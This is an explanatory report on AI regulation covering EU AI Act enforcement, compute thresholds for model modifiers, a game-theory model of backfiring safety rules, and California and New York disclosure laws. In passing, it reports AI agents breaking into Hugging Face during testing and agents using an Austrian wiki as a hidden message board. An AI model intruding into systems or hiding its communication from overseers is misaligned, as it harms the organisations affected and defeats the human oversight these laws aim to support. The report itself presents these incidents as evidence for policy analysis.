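Any case would face a legal difficulty, because the Act exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such events, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission could respond that the guidelines treat everything a provider does with a model from the start of its main training run as part of one life cycle, and require risk assessment throughout. Even if a case led to a fine, it would be weak evidence that the Act works against misuse, because no customer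 misused a model in these incidents.

The AI Office also has few people for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. On September 7 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about another episode, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say when it received the report, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

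The amendments that introduced the nudifier ban left the duties on model providers in force but postponed most of the rules for downstream companies. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in courts or education, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes a provider

A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

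For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, which puts the model above the systemic-risk threshold. A company that modifies this model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. The table applies this test to four invented modifications.

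| Modification | New tokens | Compute | Share of original | Becomes a provider? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing refusals with 1,000 short examples | 500,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.000003% | No |
| Training on legal documents | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.007% | No |
| Extensive training on computer code | 3 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 20% | No |
| Broad retraining in several languages | 6 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |

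At the chip speed and efficiency the guidelines use in an example, the legal training would take about 670 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost roughly $1,300 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold would take about 3.4 million chip-hours and cost $6.7 million. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes it as exceptional for a modifier to become a provider.

The threshold is based on how much training a company did, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the resulting model is. Removing a model's refusals may be the most dangerous modification in the table, but it uses a ten-millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increased systemic risk, though a company that relied on the published figure would have a strong counterargument.

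A different threshold applies if the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, this threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company that trained the model on code would exceed it and become a provider only because the original developer had kept its compute secret.

Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying an ordinary model needs to document only their own changes and data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the extra duties for such models, including evaluation and incident reporting.

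A company can also become a provider without modifying a model. Suppose a developer outside the EU supplies a model to a foreign software firm under terms that clearly exclude use in the EU. If the firm builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the firm becomes the model's provider. It might then have to assess the risks of a model it didn't train and may know little about.

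### What providers and deployers each know

A provider's tests may not reveal how a model will behave in a customer's business. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices. Claude lost money at first but did much better after Anthropic improved the model and added a second AI as its manager. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

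The losses were trivial, but a company that puts a similar agent in charge of supplier payments could lose far more to a fraudster. The provider knows how easily people can manipulate the model, while the deployer, the organisation using it, knows which suppliers are genuine and how large a normal payment is. Preventing the fraud may require both.

The Act assumes that regulators can assess a fairly stable product and assign each duty to a clearly defined party. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these assumptions fit agents badly, because an agent makes its own plans, uses outside tools and may involve several companies. Most of the Act's duties on AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, and many agents fall outside that category.

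Williams and colleagues identify a similar gap for companies that modify models, because the original developer and the modifier, each working alone, may be unable to judge the effect of a change. Even an improvement can add risk. For example, training a model to find flaws in a company's own software can make the model better at attacking other people's software.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to require the original provider to limit or screen modifications. Regulators would deal with a few well-resourced companies, and a provider that fine-tunes a hosted model for customers could check the customers' training data. But the provider might forbid harmless changes to protect itself, and it could not enforce limits on people who had downloaded the weights.

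Regulators could instead place duties on downstream developers, such as testing a modified model for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. Small companies would find this hardest to afford. If a test cost €50,000, requiring one from each of the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's OpenAI service at the end of 2023 would cost €900 million. If a regulator could identify the riskiest 1 percent and require tests only from them, the cost would fall to €9 million.

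Governments could also publish guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies to companies that modify models, instead of making new rules. This would burden lawful developers least, but someone who removes safeguards to sell a model to criminals will not follow voluntary guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and some duties on upstream providers to reduce the risks of modification. They would add duties on downstream developers only where those developers could still raise risk unacceptably. This is sensible, but regulators could not identify them with a compute threshold. A better test would be based on what the modification does, such as whether it trains the model on data about dangerous viruses or removes refusals from a model offered to the public. Under this test, regulators would have to judge more cases individually and would need an exception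 for researchers who remove safeguards to study them.

Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that disclosure by providers is not enough when many parties share responsibility, and that regulators need better ways to monitor agents in use. Such monitoring would take expertise and money that governments currently struggle to supply. It could also expose confidential business activity, since an agent's records may include a company's emails and payments.

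### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A badly designed duty on downstream firms could make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen, using a mathematical game between an upstream firm that builds a general-purpose AI and a downstream firm that adapts it.

The upstream firm moves first and raises the product's safety from zero to a level b₀, at a cost of b₀². The downstream firm then raises safety to b₁, at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue is b₁, and the firms divide it in shares agreed beforehand. Either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. (The authors also allow the firms' costs to differ, but this simple case is enough to show the effect.)

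Suppose the firms divide the revenue equally. Each receives half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it adds. A firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last, and adding more than 0.25 isn't worthwhile. Final safety is therefore 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver safety of at least 0.40, which the product already exceeds. The upstream firm can now invest nothing and leave the downstream firm to reach 0.40 alone. The downstream firm would pay 0.16 and receive 0.20, so it would still rather comply than walk away. The upstream firm would receive 0.20 at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing in safety. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

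The table applies the game's formulas to several rules, keeping the equal division of revenue.

| Rule | Safety added upstream | Safety added downstream | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
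| Downstream minimum of 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Upstream minimum of 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Upstream 0.50, downstream 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal shares, the rule lowers safety if the downstream minimum is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, the upstream firm would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. Above 0.50, the rule raises safety, although the upstream firm may still leave most of the safety work to its customer. At a minimum of 1.00, the downstream firm makes no profit, so any unexpected expense could lead it to abandon the product.

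Setting minimums for both firms also raises safety to 1.00, and both earn more than they would without a rule. The firms could not achieve this by promising each other to do more, because once the upstream firm had invested, the downstream firm would earn most by breaking its promise and adding only 0.25. A law makes the promise believable, which may help to explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

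Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this kind of game, some minimum safety requirement on the downstream firm, set just below the unregulated safety level, backfires whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. They also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which firms invest in performance as well as safety, and again found weak rules that backfired.

### What would break the result

In the game, safety is a single quantity, and the downstream firm can supply whatever the upstream firm leaves out. This assumption is plausible for some protections, such as filtering a chatbot's answers, but much less plausible for removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model, which an application company can't do. If the downstream firm could not reach the minimum alone, it would abandon the deal, so the upstream firm would have to invest in safety to keep its customer.

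Competition could also prevent the effect. Under the minimum of 0.40, the downstream firm's profit falls from 0.19 to 0.04, so it would want to switch to a rival provider that still invested in safety. A provider would have a further reason to keep investing if it had other customers who were not under the rule, because they would pay less for a less safe model.

The result also depends on customers paying for safety. Buyers may pay for a medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, but few will pay extra to protect strangers from scam letters. If a provider currently does nothing to protect those strangers, a weak rule can't make it do less. A weak rule is therefore more likely to backfire for harms to customers than for misuse against bystanders, unless the provider already protects bystanders out of concern for its reputation.

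The game assumes perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues did not test it on real companies, so it is best read as a warning about a possible mistake. The EU's duties on systemic-risk models reduce the danger, because providers of those models will already have to manage certain risks when the high-risk rules reach downstream companies in 2027. Providers of ordinary models will still mainly have to disclose information. If the downstream rules are weak, those providers could leave more of the safety work to their customers.

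### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish information about new models, protect employees who raise concerns, and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

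SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It sets no limit on acceptable risk and gives the state no general power to stop a release. It can still prevent some harm, because a developer that promises to withhold a dangerous model and then releases it may have to pay a penalty of up to $1 million, although a developer can avoid that penalty by promising less.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it, went further than California's law and would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that prohibition and brought the act close to California's law, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act was signed in December 2025 and was due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

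The EU goes further than either state because it requires providers of the largest models to reduce risks and lets the Commission order changes to a model or its withdrawal. None of these laws would do much about everyday misuse such as scams. The two states' laws cover only disasters, and the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest models, although much smaller models can write convincing scam letters.

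### Evidence of reduced harm

Nobody seems to have published evidence that any of these laws has reduced misuse. The EU's duties had applied for almost a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though the Commission could not yet impose fines. The duties may have prevented other incidents, so this one failure doesn't show that they are useless.

Better safety practices would not prove that the laws worked either. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published plans for managing dangerous abilities before the EU's duties applied. The laws may make it harder for these companies to abandon their plans under competitive pressure, but that benefit would be visible only if a company tried to. Counts of reported incidents will also be hard to interpret, because they may rise as companies report more, even while harm falls.

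Independent testers could compare models trained with slightly more and slightly less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, giving both groups the same dangerous and lawful requests every few months. If the models above the threshold began to refuse more of the dangerous requests while the others did not, the duties would be a likely cause. The tests would also show how many more lawful requests the models above the threshold refused.
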